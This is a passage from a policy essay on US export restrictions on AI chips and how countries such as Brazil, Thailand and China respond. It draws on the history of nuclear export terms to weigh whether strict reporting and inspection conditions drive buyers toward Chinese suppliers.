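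Brazil has been more open about considering alternatives. Jornal de Brasília's *Governo Lula avalia impacto de restrição dos EUA à importação de chips* (2026) reported the day after the announcement that President Lula's government was assessing the rule's effects. Queiroz (2026) explains in *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil por suspeita de desvio* that the rule could affect the government's purchase of a supercomputer and private data centers that benefit from the Redata tax scheme. Serpro's talks with Huawei became public about two weeks later. The rule may have made those talks more urgent, but it probably did not start them, since Serpro had already finished its tests.

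Thailand and Indonesia face the same licence requirement. According to Mustaffa, BIS's November blacklisting of Megaspeed and its affiliates also extended to Thailand. Both countries could sensibly wait to see what Singapore gets by cooperating.

Besides threatening countermeasures, China's commerce ministry called for consultation and said the rule departed from what the two countries' leaders had agreed, according to Global Times. China has shown that it can claim similar rights over its own exports. In October 2025 it announced that foreign companies would need its permission to sell some products containing even small amounts of Chinese rare-earth metals, then, after talks with the United States, suspended the requirement for a year. Chipmakers in Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands all use materials or parts that depend on rare earths. They might hesitate to join a suppliers' group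 if membership made them a target for Chinese retaliation.

### Do stricter terms drive buyers away?

A supplier that demands reports and inspections learns more about the customers it keeps but may lose others. Decades of nuclear trade provide evidence on this tradeoff, though it is hard to separate the effect of American terms from everything else that affected American reactor builders.

In *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation as Nonproliferation*, Varnum reviews the argument around 2012, when some members of Congress wanted every partner to give up enrichment and reprocessing. American companies' share of the world market had fallen steeply by then. Many other suppliers asked only for what the NSG guidelines required, and often did not insist on a broad cooperation agreement first. Critics of the proposal argued that stricter terms would leave the United States with fewer partners and less influence.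 Varnum also cites the reply that officials had predicted the same of the 1978 act, yet the United States went on to conclude agreements with many countries under it. Some governments valued American approval for its own sake.

Turkey's case suggests a limit to what a partner will accept. Varnum interviewed people in Ankara and Istanbul and concluded that Turkey wanted an agreement badly but would not have given up its right to enrich uranium to get one. The United States did not demand that it do so, and instead delayed the agreement until 2008, by which time Turkey had joined the NSG and tightened its export controls. Demanding that Turkey permanently give up enrichment would probably have achieved less.

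The UAE accepted much stricter terms and then, in December 2009, ordered four reactors from South Korea. The United States lost the main contract but kept much of its influence, because the Korean design used American technology and required American export approval. The United States is in a similar position with chips designed in America and made in Taiwan. It can insist on its terms even when another country makes the sale, as long as the buyer has no good alternative without American technology.

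In the chip trade, price already attracts some buyers to China, whatever the export terms. C-Level Folha's *IA chinesa avança no Brasil com preço da nuvem 40% menor* (2026) described Chinese cloud companies gaining ground in Brazil with government contracts and prices up to 40 percent lower. It appeared on the morning of November 16, too early to describe a reaction to the rule. Uncertainty can also do harm before any rule exists. Teoh's *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (2026) reported on November 13 that bankers had halted about half of the financing deals for planned Malaysian data centers. The bankers did not yet know what the United States would require, and clear terms might have worried them less.

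Tang and Tran argue that each new layer of monitoring can encourage a country to rely on its own computing power, and so shorten the time that American companies have influence over it. They write mainly about China, whose government also fears that American checks will help American spies. Their own evidence suggests that lenient terms would not have kept China as a customer, because an exporter's conditions make little difference to a government determined to become self-sufficient. When the United States allowed H200 sales, Beijing reportedly approved some imports only if the buyer also bought Chinese chips.

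Most host states want good chips at a fair price, and for now China cannot supply many countries at once. A group of suppliers that introduced reporting terms soon would therefore lose few large sites to Chinese suppliers. It might lose many if it waited until Huawei had chips to spare. The NSG's founders had a similar advantage in 1975, when only a few countries could sell a complete reactor.

The suppliers could reduce the risk further by asking less of smaller buyers. Tang and Tran describe a "tiered" approach in which the strictest checks apply only to the most advanced chips. They report that their working group generally thought this "quite doable" for foreign data centers, because the exporter can attach the conditions to the sale. A Brazilian university with 500 older accelerators might only have to keep its register entry up to date. The owner of a site with 50,000 new ones would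 have to report its training runs and admit inspectors, but it would also find it hardest to buy that many chips in China.
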